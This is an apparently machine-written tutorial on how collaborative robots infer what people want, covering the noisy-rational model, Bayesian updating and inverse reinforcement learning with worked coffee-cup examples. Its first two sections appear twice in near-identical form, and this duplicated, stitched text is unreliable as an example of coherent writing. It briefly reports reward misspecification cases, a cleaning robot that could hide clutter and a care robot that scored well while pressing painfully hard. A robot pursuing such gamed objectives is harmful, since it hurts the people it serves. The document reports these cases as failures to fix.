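# How robots infer what people want when they work together

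## What a robot partner has to find out

Human–robot collaboration is the study of robots that share a task with people, such as an arm that hands parts to a worker at an assembly bench or one that feeds someone who cannot lift a spoon. The robot cannot directly observe what its partner wants, so it has to infer this from the partner's movements, pushes on the arm, and spoken instructions. The methods for doing so come largely from probability theory but also draw heavily on economics and psychology.

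Suppose a person and a robot arm are clearing a table. The person is stacking plates, and the arm has to carry a full cup of coffee past an open laptop to a tray at the far end. The robot does not know what the person will do next. If the person is about to reach for the plate beside the laptop, the hand and the arm will collide there. The robot also does not know what the person wants it to do, which presumably includes keeping the cup level and may include going around the laptop, even if that takes longer. Knowing one of these things does not give the robot the other. With a perfect prediction of the hand's movement, the arm would avoid a collision but could still swing the coffee over the keyboard.

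### The terms

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. The running example in Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) is a robot arm carrying a mug down to a table beside a seated person. *Physical Interaction as Communication*, their paper, defines the state as the positions and velocities of the arm's joints. For the table-clearing scene, the state would also have to include the person's hand and the objects on the table. An *action* is what either party does in one time step, such as the robot applying motor torques or the person pushing the arm. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions.

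A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour, and a *cost function* is a rule that scores how bad a course of action is by weighing the features. The usual form is a weighted sum. For the cup it might be:

C(ξ; θ) = θ₁ × closeness to the laptop + θ₂ × tilt of the cup + θ₃ × length of the path

Here ξ is a trajectory, the robot sums each feature along it, and the weights θ express how much each feature matters. Many papers use a reward function instead, which is the same function with the sign reversed. The weights can only express preferences that depend on the listed features. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a person who wants the arm to avoid the laptop only when the cup it is carrying is open. No setting of the three weights above captures this preference, because none of the features depends on whether the cup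 is open.

Different authors in this field use "intention" to mean a strategy, a choice of object or a taste. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) splits it into goals and preferences, which is clearer. A *goal* is the end state the person is trying to reach, such as having the cup on the tray or a particular plate in hand. A *preference* is how the person wants a goal reached, or how they want the robot to behave on the way. The *human policy* is the rule by which the person chooses actions, given the situation and the goal. The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the possible goals or cost functions.

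If an engineer writes the weights down instead of having the robot infer them, the objective fits only the situations the engineer thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers check a reward against a few training scenarios, and then the robot meets a new one in which the same reward leads to behaviour nobody wanted. The paper proposes treating the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example of a flawed objective: a cleaning robot meant to minimise visible clutter could score very well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

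Letting a language model write and revise the reward has not solved this problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Even a flawless reward would suit only one person. Losey and colleagues point out that objectives differ between users and can change from one day to the next.

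### From behaviour to belief

The standard way to revise a belief is Bayes' rule. In words: the new probability of an explanation is its old probability, multiplied by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that explanation were true, and then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the explanations add up to one. In symbols, with θ for the explanation and ξ for the behaviour:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) × P(θ) / P(ξ)

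The rule is uncontroversial. All the difficulty sits in P(ξ | θ), the probability that a person with wishes θ would behave in the way the robot has just seen. To fill it in, the robot needs a model of how people choose, and most of the field uses the same one. Under the *noisy-rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model, people usually choose low-cost actions, and the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially as its cost rises:

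P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−β × C(ξ; θ))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the available trajectories turns the values into probabilities. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the lowest-cost trajectory. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of picking the lowest-cost trajectory approaches 1. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost, since doubling every cost and halving β leaves the model unchanged.

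A made-up example shows how β affects what the robot infers. Suppose the robot considers only two possible cost functions. For a careful person, carrying a cup over the laptop has a cost of 3 and going round it has a cost of 1. For a brisk person, going over has a cost of 1 and going round has a cost of 2. The robot initially gives each a probability of 0.50, then sees the person carry their own cup round the laptop. With β = 1, a careful person would do this with probability 0.88 and a brisk person with probability 0.27, so the robot's belief that the person is careful rises to 0.77. With β = 3, it rises to 0.95. With β = 0, it stays at 0.50, because both types of person would choose at random and the observation can't distinguish them.

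The jump to 0.95 depends on how consistently the robot assumes the person acts on their preferences. The person may be brisk and have gone round only because a chair was in the way. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β increases. A robot that overestimates its partner's consistency can therefore become confident in the wrong answer.

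The same model also produces the forecast. To predict the person, the robot averages over its belief:

P(ξ) = Σ b(θ) × P(ξ | θ)

where b(θ) is the current belief and the sum runs over the candidate cost functions. In the example with β = 1, the chance that the person takes the next cup round the laptop too was 0.57 before the observation and is 0.74 after it. Bobu and colleagues stress this double use: inferring what somebody wants and predicting what they will do both need a model of behaviour conditional on intent. But the calculation concerns the person's own carrying. Whether the robot should take its cup round as well depends on a further assumption, that people hold the robot to the standard they apply to themselves, and they often may not.

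This formula has its roots in Luce's axiom of choice, from mathematical psychology, under which the probability of picking an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the available options. Early work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the cost function that would explain observed behaviour, assumed perfect demonstrators. Ghosal and colleagues recount how several groups then arrived at the exponential form in different ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it by assuming that a person settles for an outcome that is, on average, within some margin of the best. The maximum-entropy distribution under this assumption, which is the one that adds the fewest further assumptions, is the noisy-rational model. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

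Two weaknesses of the model matter especially for robots. The first is that Luce designed it for distinct options, whereas many trajectories are nearly identical. Bobu and colleagues give the example of two equally good routes around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, which the model gives a probability of 0.5 each. If two near-copies of the right-hand route are added, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed. Arm movements have many near-copies, and some have more than others, which skews both predictions and inferences. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to trajectories with many close neighbours.

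The noisy-rational model's other, more serious weakness is that it treats errors as random scatter around the best choice, when people also err in consistent directions. They misjudge small probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and stop searching once something is good enough. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that no amount of noise represents this properly, and a robot using the model is liable to read a habitual mistake as a preference. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a robot can't learn both the mistakes and the preferences from behaviour alone. Even with a bias towards simpler explanations, behaviour can't exclude the hypothesis that people act so as to frustrate their own wishes, so some assumption about how people choose has to come from outside the data. Judging by both its critics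 and its users, I think the noisy-rational model survives because it is tractable and the alternatives require more knowledge of human error than anyone has.

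## What a robot partner has to find out

Human–robot collaboration is the branch of robotics in which machines share a task with people. A robot arm might hand parts to a fitter at an assembly bench, or feed somebody who cannot lift a spoon. The robot cannot observe what its partner has in mind, so it has to infer it from the partner's movements, pushes on the robot's arm, and spoken instructions. The methods for doing so come largely from probability theory, with a good deal borrowed from economics and psychology.

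Suppose a person and a robot arm are clearing a table. The person is stacking plates, and the arm has to carry a full cup of coffee to a tray at the far end, with an open laptop in between. The robot doesn't know two things. The first is what the person will do next. If the person is about to reach for the plate beside the laptop, their hand and the arm will collide there. The second is what the person wants the robot to do, which presumably includes keeping the cup level and may include going around the laptop, even if that takes longer. Knowing one of these doesn't tell the robot the other. Even if it predicted the hand's movement perfectly and avoided a collision, it could still swing the coffee over the keyboard.

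### The terms

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a robot arm carrying a mug down to a table beside a seated person, and defines the state as the positions and velocities of the arm's joints. In the table-clearing scene, the state would also have to include the person's hand and the objects on the table. An *action* is what either party does in one time step, such as the torques of the robot's motors or a push from the person. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end.

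A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour, and a *cost function* is a rule that scores how bad a course of action is by weighing the features. The usual form is a weighted sum. For the cup it might be:

C(ξ; θ) = θ₁ × closeness to the laptop + θ₂ × tilt of the cup + θ₃ × length of the path

Here ξ is a trajectory, the robot sums each feature over the whole trajectory, and the weights θ express how much each feature matters. Many papers write a reward function instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. The list of features limits what the weights can express. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, consider a person who wants the arm to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but does not mind when the cup is closed. No setting of the three weights above can capture this preference, because none of the features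 depends on whether the cup is closed.

In this field, "intention" can mean a strategy, a choice of object or a taste, depending on the author. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) uses a clearer division of intent into goals and preferences. A *goal* is the end state the person is trying to reach, such as holding a particular plate. A *preference* concerns how the person wants a goal reached, or how they want the robot to behave on the way. The *human policy* is the rule by which the person chooses actions, given the situation and the goal. The robot's *belief* is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to the possible goals or cost functions.

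If an engineer writes the weights down instead of having the robot infer them, the objective will fit the situations the engineer thought of but may not fit others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers have a few training scenarios in mind, and the robot then meets a new one in which the same reward leads to behaviour nobody wanted. The paper proposes treating the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter. It could score very well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

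Letting a language model write and revise the reward has not solved this problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Even a flawless reward might suit only one person. Losey and colleagues point out that objectives differ between users and can change from day to day.

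### From behaviour to belief

The standard way to revise a belief is Bayes' rule. In words: the new probability of an explanation is its old probability, multiplied by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that explanation were true, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all the explanations add up to one. In symbols, with θ for the explanation and ξ for the behaviour:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) × P(θ) / P(ξ)

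The difficulty sits in P(ξ | θ), the probability that a person with wishes θ would behave in the way the robot has just seen. To fill it in, the robot needs a model of how people choose, and much of the field uses the same one. Under the *noisy-rational model*, also known as the Boltzmann model, people usually choose low-cost actions, and the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially as its cost rises:

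P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−β × C(ξ; θ))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each value by the sum of the same expression over all the available trajectories turns the values into probabilities. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the lowest-cost option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of the lowest-cost option approaches 1. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost, since doubling every cost and halving β leaves the model unchanged.

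A made-up example shows how β affects the robot's conclusions. Suppose the robot considers only two cost functions. For a careful person, carrying a cup over the laptop has a cost of 3 and going round it has a cost of 1. For a brisk person, going over has a cost of 1 and going round has a cost of 2. The robot starts by considering them equally likely, then sees the person carry their own cup round the laptop. With β = 1, a careful person would do that with probability 0.88 and a brisk one with probability 0.27, so the robot's probability that the person is careful rises to 0.77. With β = 3, the same observation raises it to 0.95. With β = 0, it stays at 0.50 because random behaviour carries no information.

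The jump to 0.95 depends on the robot's assumption about how consistent the person is. The person may be brisk and have gone round absent-mindedly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β goes up. A robot that overestimates its partner's consistency can therefore become confident in the wrong answer.

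The same model also produces the forecast. To predict the person, the robot averages over its belief:

P(ξ) = Σ b(θ) × P(ξ | θ)

where b(θ) is the current belief and the sum runs over the candidate cost functions. In the example with β = 1, the chance that the person takes the next cup round the laptop too was 0.57 before the observation and is 0.74 after it. So inferring what somebody wants and predicting what they will do both rest on one model of behaviour, as Bobu and colleagues stress. But the calculation concerns the person's own carrying. Whether the robot should take its cup round as well depends on a further assumption, that people hold the robot to the standard they apply to themselves.

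The formula goes back to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology, under which the probability of picking an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Early work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the cost function that would explain observed behaviour, assumed perfect demonstrators. Several groups then arrived at the exponential form with different motivations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it by assuming that a person settles for an outcome that is, on average, within some margin of the best. The noisy-rational model is the maximum-entropy distribution that fits this description, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

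Luce's axiom suits distinct options, but trajectories vary continuously. Bobu and colleagues give the example of two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right, each with a probability of 0.5 under the model. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed. Some arm movements have many more near-copies than others, which skews both predictions and inferences. Bobu and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to trajectories that have many close neighbours.

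A deeper objection is that people also err in consistent directions. They misjudge small probabilities, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and stop searching once something is good enough. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that random noise cannot account for these errors, and that a robot using the noisy-rational model is liable to read a habitual mistake as a preference. Nor can the robot learn both the mistakes and the preferences from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour, even with a bias towards simpler explanations, cannot rule out the hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own wishes. The robot therefore needs some assumption about how people choose that comes from outside the data. The noisy-rational assumption is easy to compute with, which probably explains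 its popularity better than its accuracy does.

### Two players with hidden rewards

So far the person has acted and the robot has watched. At a real table each responds to the other. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, therefore writes the interaction as a game with two players. The state x covers the world, the robot and the person. At each step the robot takes an action u_R, the person takes an action u_H, and each collects a reward:

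robot: r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R)

person: r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H)

Each player's reward depends on both players' actions. For example, a robot arm that blocks the plates slows the person down. The parameters θ_R and θ_H are hidden, so neither player necessarily knows the other's. Each player's total is the sum of its rewards up to some time horizon.

Working robots predict what a person will do by using simplified models of how people respond to the robot, rather than by solving this game. Solving it would mean finding an equilibrium, a pair of plans such that neither player could do better by changing their own plan alone, and using the person's plan as the prediction. Dragan gives three reasons why this fails. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and the robot could not tell from even a complete list which one the person is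 following. If hand and arm both need the gap beside the laptop, for example, "the person goes first and the robot waits" can be one equilibrium and "the robot goes first and the person waits" another. Third, people do not make everyday decisions this way, so a solution would predict their behavior poorly even if a computer could produce it instantly.

The formulation is still useful because it shows what each simplification leaves out. It also raises an awkward question about θ_R: should a robot take its own reward as given? Robots ordinarily do, but Dragan argues that a robot meant to help somebody should not, and she cites King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. Such a robot should optimise whatever the person wants, so its objective is in the person's head. Losey and colleagues model this directly by treating the person's weights as a hidden part of the state and every push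 on the robot's arm as an observation of them.

### What counts as evidence

Besides pushes, the robot can learn from the person's words, from their movements during the task, and from *demonstrations*, which are trajectories a person produces to show how a task should be done. Jeon and colleagues show that many of these kinds of evidence fit the noisy-rational model once the designer has specified which options the person was choosing among and which robot trajectory each option stands for.

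| What the person does | Options the person chose among | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Compares two motions | The two on display | The preferred motion |
| Pushes the arm | Every push possible at that moment | The planned motion, bent smoothly through the corrected point |
| Gives an instruction | Everything they could have said | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |
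| Switches the robot off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | The motion so far, followed by standing still |

The off switch shows why the list of options matters. A robot can learn from a person pressing it because the person could have let the robot carry on. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to the state of a room, where shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence that somebody cares about the row. The weak point is that the designer has to guess the options, since the person never states them, and a wrong guess can distort the inference.

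Each kind of evidence is also incomplete. Someone who pushes the arm away from the laptop also moves it further from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and Ngui and colleagues note that the person could have intended any of these. If the cup and laptop are both standing on the table, the arm's motion gives no evidence that the person wants them kept apart. The person can say so directly, but "keep the cup away from the laptop" doesn't specify how far away or how much extra time the robot may take.

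### Where the problem comes up

The most useful overview of the settings in which people and robots work together is a review by Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*. In a *handover*, it helps the robot to estimate where the object will change hands, or which object the person is about to offer or take. In a *shared workspace*, such as an assembly bench, the robot needs to know what steps the person plans to take and in what order, and it may also have to work out what the person wants it to do. Sometimes both hold the same object, and the robot has to infer where the object is going. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers the robot with limited or imprecise input, for instance from a touchscreen or an eye tracker, and the robot supplies the rest of the movement. The review also covers *social navigation*,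 in which robots move among pedestrians.

How much a robot needs to know about a person's movements and goals depends on the setting. A robot crossing a corridor mostly needs to predict where people will be in the next few seconds, and it seldom needs to know why. In shared autonomy, the person is already giving the robot input, so the robot has little need to predict the person's movements and works almost entirely on inferring the goal behind the input. The table-clearing arm shares a workspace with a person, so it has to predict the person's movements and infer their goal.

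Hoffman and colleagues sort the methods into two broad families. One uses Bayes' rule to compute probabilities over goals, often within a model of how the task unfolds step by step. These methods are easy to interpret but depend heavily on the designer's assumptions. The other trains a neural network or a simpler statistical model to map observations directly to goals. This requires fewer explicit assumptions but a lot of data, and good data on people working with robots are hard to collect. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots, repeats this division and ranks inferring what a person intends as more mature than inferring what the person believes or what the person and the robot both know.

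The review sets aside the large area of learning human preferences and learning from demonstration, though it acknowledges that these methods plainly involve inferring intentions, and it does discuss several systems that learn from corrections. The omission reflects how the research has often divided. An older classification in *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bütepage and Kragic, 2017) suggests one reason. It puts learning from demonstration under "instruction", where the person leads and the robot follows, and reserves "collaboration" for partners whose actions depend on each other throughout, like two cooks who notice when the other needs onions chopped.

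The division affects the mathematics. Methods for inferring intentions typically start from a short list of goals and identify which one the person is pursuing. In the shared-autonomy systems that Losey and colleagues build on, the goal is the only part of the objective the robot does not know. Preference learning often treats the goal, such as the cup on the tray, as known and estimates the weights.

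## Learning a cost function from demonstrations

Demonstrations are the most direct evidence about the weights. A person does the task a few times, often by taking hold of the robot's arm and guiding it, and the robot looks for a cost function under which those movements would have been sensible choices. For the coffee cup, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose the features. An engineer lists what the cost function may weigh, such as path length and nearness to the laptop.
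2. Collect demonstrations. The person takes the cup to the tray several times, preferably with the laptop in different places.
3. Fit the weights. An algorithm adjusts θ until the demonstrations look likely compared with the other paths the person could have taken.
4. Plan with the fitted cost. A motion planner finds the lowest-cost path for the scene in front of the robot, which may differ from every scene in the demonstrations.
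5. Inspect the behaviour. Somebody watches the arm and, if it does something odd, goes back to the features or collects more demonstrations.

### Copying the actions instead

*Behavioural cloning* learns a policy from demonstrations without a cost function. It pairs each state with the action the person took there and trains the policy to choose the same actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the example of a driver who turns right at a particular intersection. Cloning trains the policy to turn right there, whereas a cost function could represent the reason for the turn, such as avoiding a slow road, which still applies at intersections the driver never reached.

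Cloning needs no planner, no list of features and no theory of how people choose. But a small error can take the arm somewhere no demonstration went, where the policy has no example to follow. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared cloning with inferring the reward on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells. One learner copied the expert's action in every cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than a learner that inferred the reward. The test favoured inference, though, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features the learner had, and the learner could compute the best policy exactly.

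Results on real arms are more mixed. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers a reward from recordings of a task, without the demonstrator's actions, and practises against that reward for under 40 minutes. They compared it with a cloning baseline that did get the actions. On picking up an object and placing it, the system's strongest saved version, which the experimenters picked afterwards, succeeded in 82% of trials and its final version in 68%, compared with 12% for cloning. Early in training, both systems carried on with the demonstrated motion after missing a grasp, but the one that practised learned to go back and try again, which partly explains the gap. On pushing a block, cloning succeeded in 94% of trials, while the system that practised reached 100% at its best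 but fell to 62% by the end of training.

Cloning is therefore the better choice when the robot will meet much the same scenes as the demonstrator, the recordings include the actions, and the robot has no chance to practise and no model to plan with. A cost function is more useful when the layout changes or when the demonstrator and robot have different bodies. For example, a gripper may be unable to reproduce a wrist movement but can keep the same distance from the laptop. A robot working with a person can also use the cost function to predict what that person will do.

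### From optimal behaviour to matching features

According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed this problem for control systems in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extended it to *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They assumed that the person acts optimally, so in every state the person's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. Very many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere.

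Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among possible rewards. They preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the alternatives, and they added a penalty to favour rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward and aimed to do as well as the expert under it, whatever it was. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total is w · μ(π), where w holds the reward weights and μ(π) the average feature totals the policy collects. Writing μ_E for the expert's totals:

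|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

A policy whose feature totals lie within ε of the expert's also scores within ε of the expert under any weights of length at most 1. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. If the feature list is incomplete, the loss grows only in proportion to the part of the reward that the features miss. That part would not be small if the features left out the laptop.

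In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the authors drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right-hand lane, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced every style, though a person chose the final policy by inspection. The fitted reward weights were a poorer guide to what the driver wanted, and Abbeel and Ng had promised only to reproduce the behaviour. For example, the nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the fitted rewards were almost equal, at 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left.

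Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidate rewards and gave each a probability. Their likelihood applies the noisy-rational model one action at a time. It scores each action by the total future reward of taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. The prior encodes what the designer knows about the task. One prior favours rewards near zero in most states, and another, for tasks with a goal, puts most of its probability at the high and low ends of the scale. Ng and Russell's method is a special case that finds the most probable reward under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, provided the expert is optimal and the robot knows the expert's whole policy.

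The resulting distribution over rewards has no convenient formula, so the algorithm samples reward functions with a random walk that visits probable ones more often, then averages the samples. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average reward has the lowest expected loss. But if a person's laptop weight is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the robot plans as if it were 2, which may not suit the person in either case. A robot that can ask the person questions should therefore look at the whole distribution before averaging it.

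### The maximum-entropy method

Very different habits can have the same average features, so matching features does not single out one behavior. Someone who alternates between passing close to the laptop and making a wide detour may be as near to it on average as someone who always keeps a moderate distance. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved this ambiguity by choosing, among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated features, the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further preference between paths. When actions have predictable outcomes, the result is the noisy-rational model applied to whole paths.

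The method fits the weights by following a gradient, and the gradient has a simple form. Write f(ξ) for the feature totals of a path, so that C(ξ; θ) = θ · f(ξ), and f̄ for their average over the demonstrations. The aim is to minimise the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

J(θ) = β θ · f̄ + log Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(−β θ · f(ξ))

Z is the normalising sum, which runs over every path the person could have taken. The first term of J has the derivative β f̄. For the second term, the derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z:

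∇ log Z(θ) = −β Σ f(ξ) exp(−β θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ) = −β Σ P(ξ | θ) f(ξ)

The last sum is E[f], the average features the model expects under the current weights. Putting the two terms together:

∇J(θ) = β (f̄ − E[f])

This gradient is the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. Each iteration of the fit takes a small step against the gradient. If the person stayed further from the laptop than the model predicted, the laptop weight goes up. The fit stops when the demonstrated and expected features agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here. When outcomes are predictable, J is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

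### Three ways past the laptop

Suppose the cup can take three paths. A goes straight over the laptop, B skirts it, and C makes a wide detour. The robot compares two sets of weights on length and nearness. Under (2, 0) the person cares only about length, and under (2, 2) the laptop matters too. With β = 1, the noisy-rational model gives:

| Path | Length | Nearness | Cost under (2, 0) | Probability | Cost under (2, 2) | Probability |
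|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 4.0 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| C | 1.8 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 0.32 |

The robot starts with a probability of 0.50 for each set of weights. One demonstration of B raises the probability that the person cares about the laptop to 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.31), or about 0.60. Three demonstrations of B, treated as independent choices, raise it to about 0.77. The probability rises slowly because somebody who cares only about length would still take B nearly a third of the time. A single demonstration of C would have raised it to 0.73, even though C is not the best path under either set of weights, because somebody who cares only about length would rarely take C.

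The gradient method isn't limited to two candidates. At the starting weights of (2, 0), the average features under the model are (1.19, 0.67), while a demonstration of B has features (1.3, 0.3). The gradient is the difference, (0.11, −0.37), so a step of size 1 moves the weights to (1.89, 0.37), and the laptop's weight is no longer zero.

If the person only ever shows B, the fit never converges, because increasing the weights keeps raising the model's probability of B towards 1. The algorithm therefore needs a prior or a penalty on large weights. If the person instead shows B twice and A and C once each, the fit converges to about (2.7, 2.1). Variation between demonstrations is useful here because it shows how firmly the person holds to their preferences.

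Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each path with 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. For trips the model had not seen, its most likely route between the start and end shared 78.8% of the distance with the driver's actual route. The fastest route, based on expected travel times, shared 72.4%. A model that assigns probabilities action by action, like Ramachandran and Amir's, reached 77.3%, so the choice of inverse method mattered less than learning from the drivers.

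They object to the action-by-action model because its probabilities depend on where routes branch. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share an opening stretch. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Equal probabilities seem right for a road map. For an arm, the two routes that share a stretch may be nearly the same movement, so 50% for the separate route is arguably the better answer, as in the earlier example of passing an obstacle on the left or the right.

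### Estimating the sum over all paths

The normalising sum has three terms when there are three paths, but more than 10⁶⁶ for an arm with seven joints that can each turn either way or stay still at each of 20 moments. E[f] also has to be recalculated over all these trajectories whenever the weights change. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing paths by working backwards from the destination and adding up, for each road segment, the contribution of everything that could follow it. Paths through the same segment then share the calculation. This method handled a map of over 300,000 segments, but it requires a limited number of distinct states and a known model of what each action does, and a torque-controlled arm touching crockery has neither.

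Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the sum from a sample of M trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−C(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ)

Here q(ξⱼ) is the probability density of sampling trajectory ξⱼ, and dividing by it corrects for trajectories sampled too often. The estimate is good only if the sample includes the low-cost trajectories, which dominate the sum. Uniform sampling would almost never produce one. The ideal procedure would draw trajectories in proportion to exp(−C), but the robot is still learning C.

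They solved this by improving the cost and the sampling together. The robot runs its current controller a few times and adds the attempts to a pool. It updates the cost function so that the demonstrations have a low cost relative to the pool, then improves the controller under the new cost and runs it again. As the controller gets better, its attempts fall closer to the low-cost region and the estimate improves. Han and colleagues train their reward on a similar contrast, so that it scores the demonstrations above the robot's own past attempts.

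Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations for each task. The cost function was a small neural network instead of a weighted sum of hand-made features. One task was to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. The researchers' own hand-written cost had made the robot move so forcefully that it cracked a plate. The other was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera.

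| | Earlier sampling method | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning, finished cost reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate in rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column matters most for the case against cloning. It shows how well the robot did when it used the finished cost function to train a new policy for a new position of the rack or cup. This kind of transfer is the main reason to learn a cost function, and it mostly failed for pouring. Finn and colleagues concluded that their cost functions for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. They suggest that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function, which amounts to a sophisticated form of imitation. The plate task shows that reusing a cost function can work, but a builder has to test it on each task.

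### Why many cost functions fit

In the three-path example, B is the lowest-cost path whenever the laptop weight is between about 0.43 and 1.67 times the length weight. Every pair of weights in that range fits the demonstrations of a person who always takes B equally well, but different pairs can lead the robot to choose different paths when the scene changes. If a chair forces B out to a length of 1.6, the robot takes A, straight over the laptop, with weights (1, 0.5), but takes C, the widest detour, with weights (1, 1.5).

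Other ambiguities arise whatever the scene:

- *The all-zero cost.* If every path costs nothing, every path is optimal, including the demonstrated one. The noisy-rational model removes some of this trouble, because zero weights predict random choices. Three demonstrations of B have a probability of 0.037 under zero weights and 0.105 under (2, 2). But they have a probability of only 0.031 under (2, 0), so zero weights can still beat a wrong theory.
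- *Rescaling.* Doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged. This is harmless until an engineer adds another term to the cost, such as a penalty for moving fast near people, and has to decide how large it should be.
- *Reward shaping.* Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that one can add a reward for each move equal to the change in some "potential", an arbitrary score attached to each state, without altering the best policy. A bonus for every centimetre of progress towards the tray is an example. If the potential is distance from the tray, all paths with the same start and end collect the same total bonus, so no behaviour can reveal whether the person "has" it.
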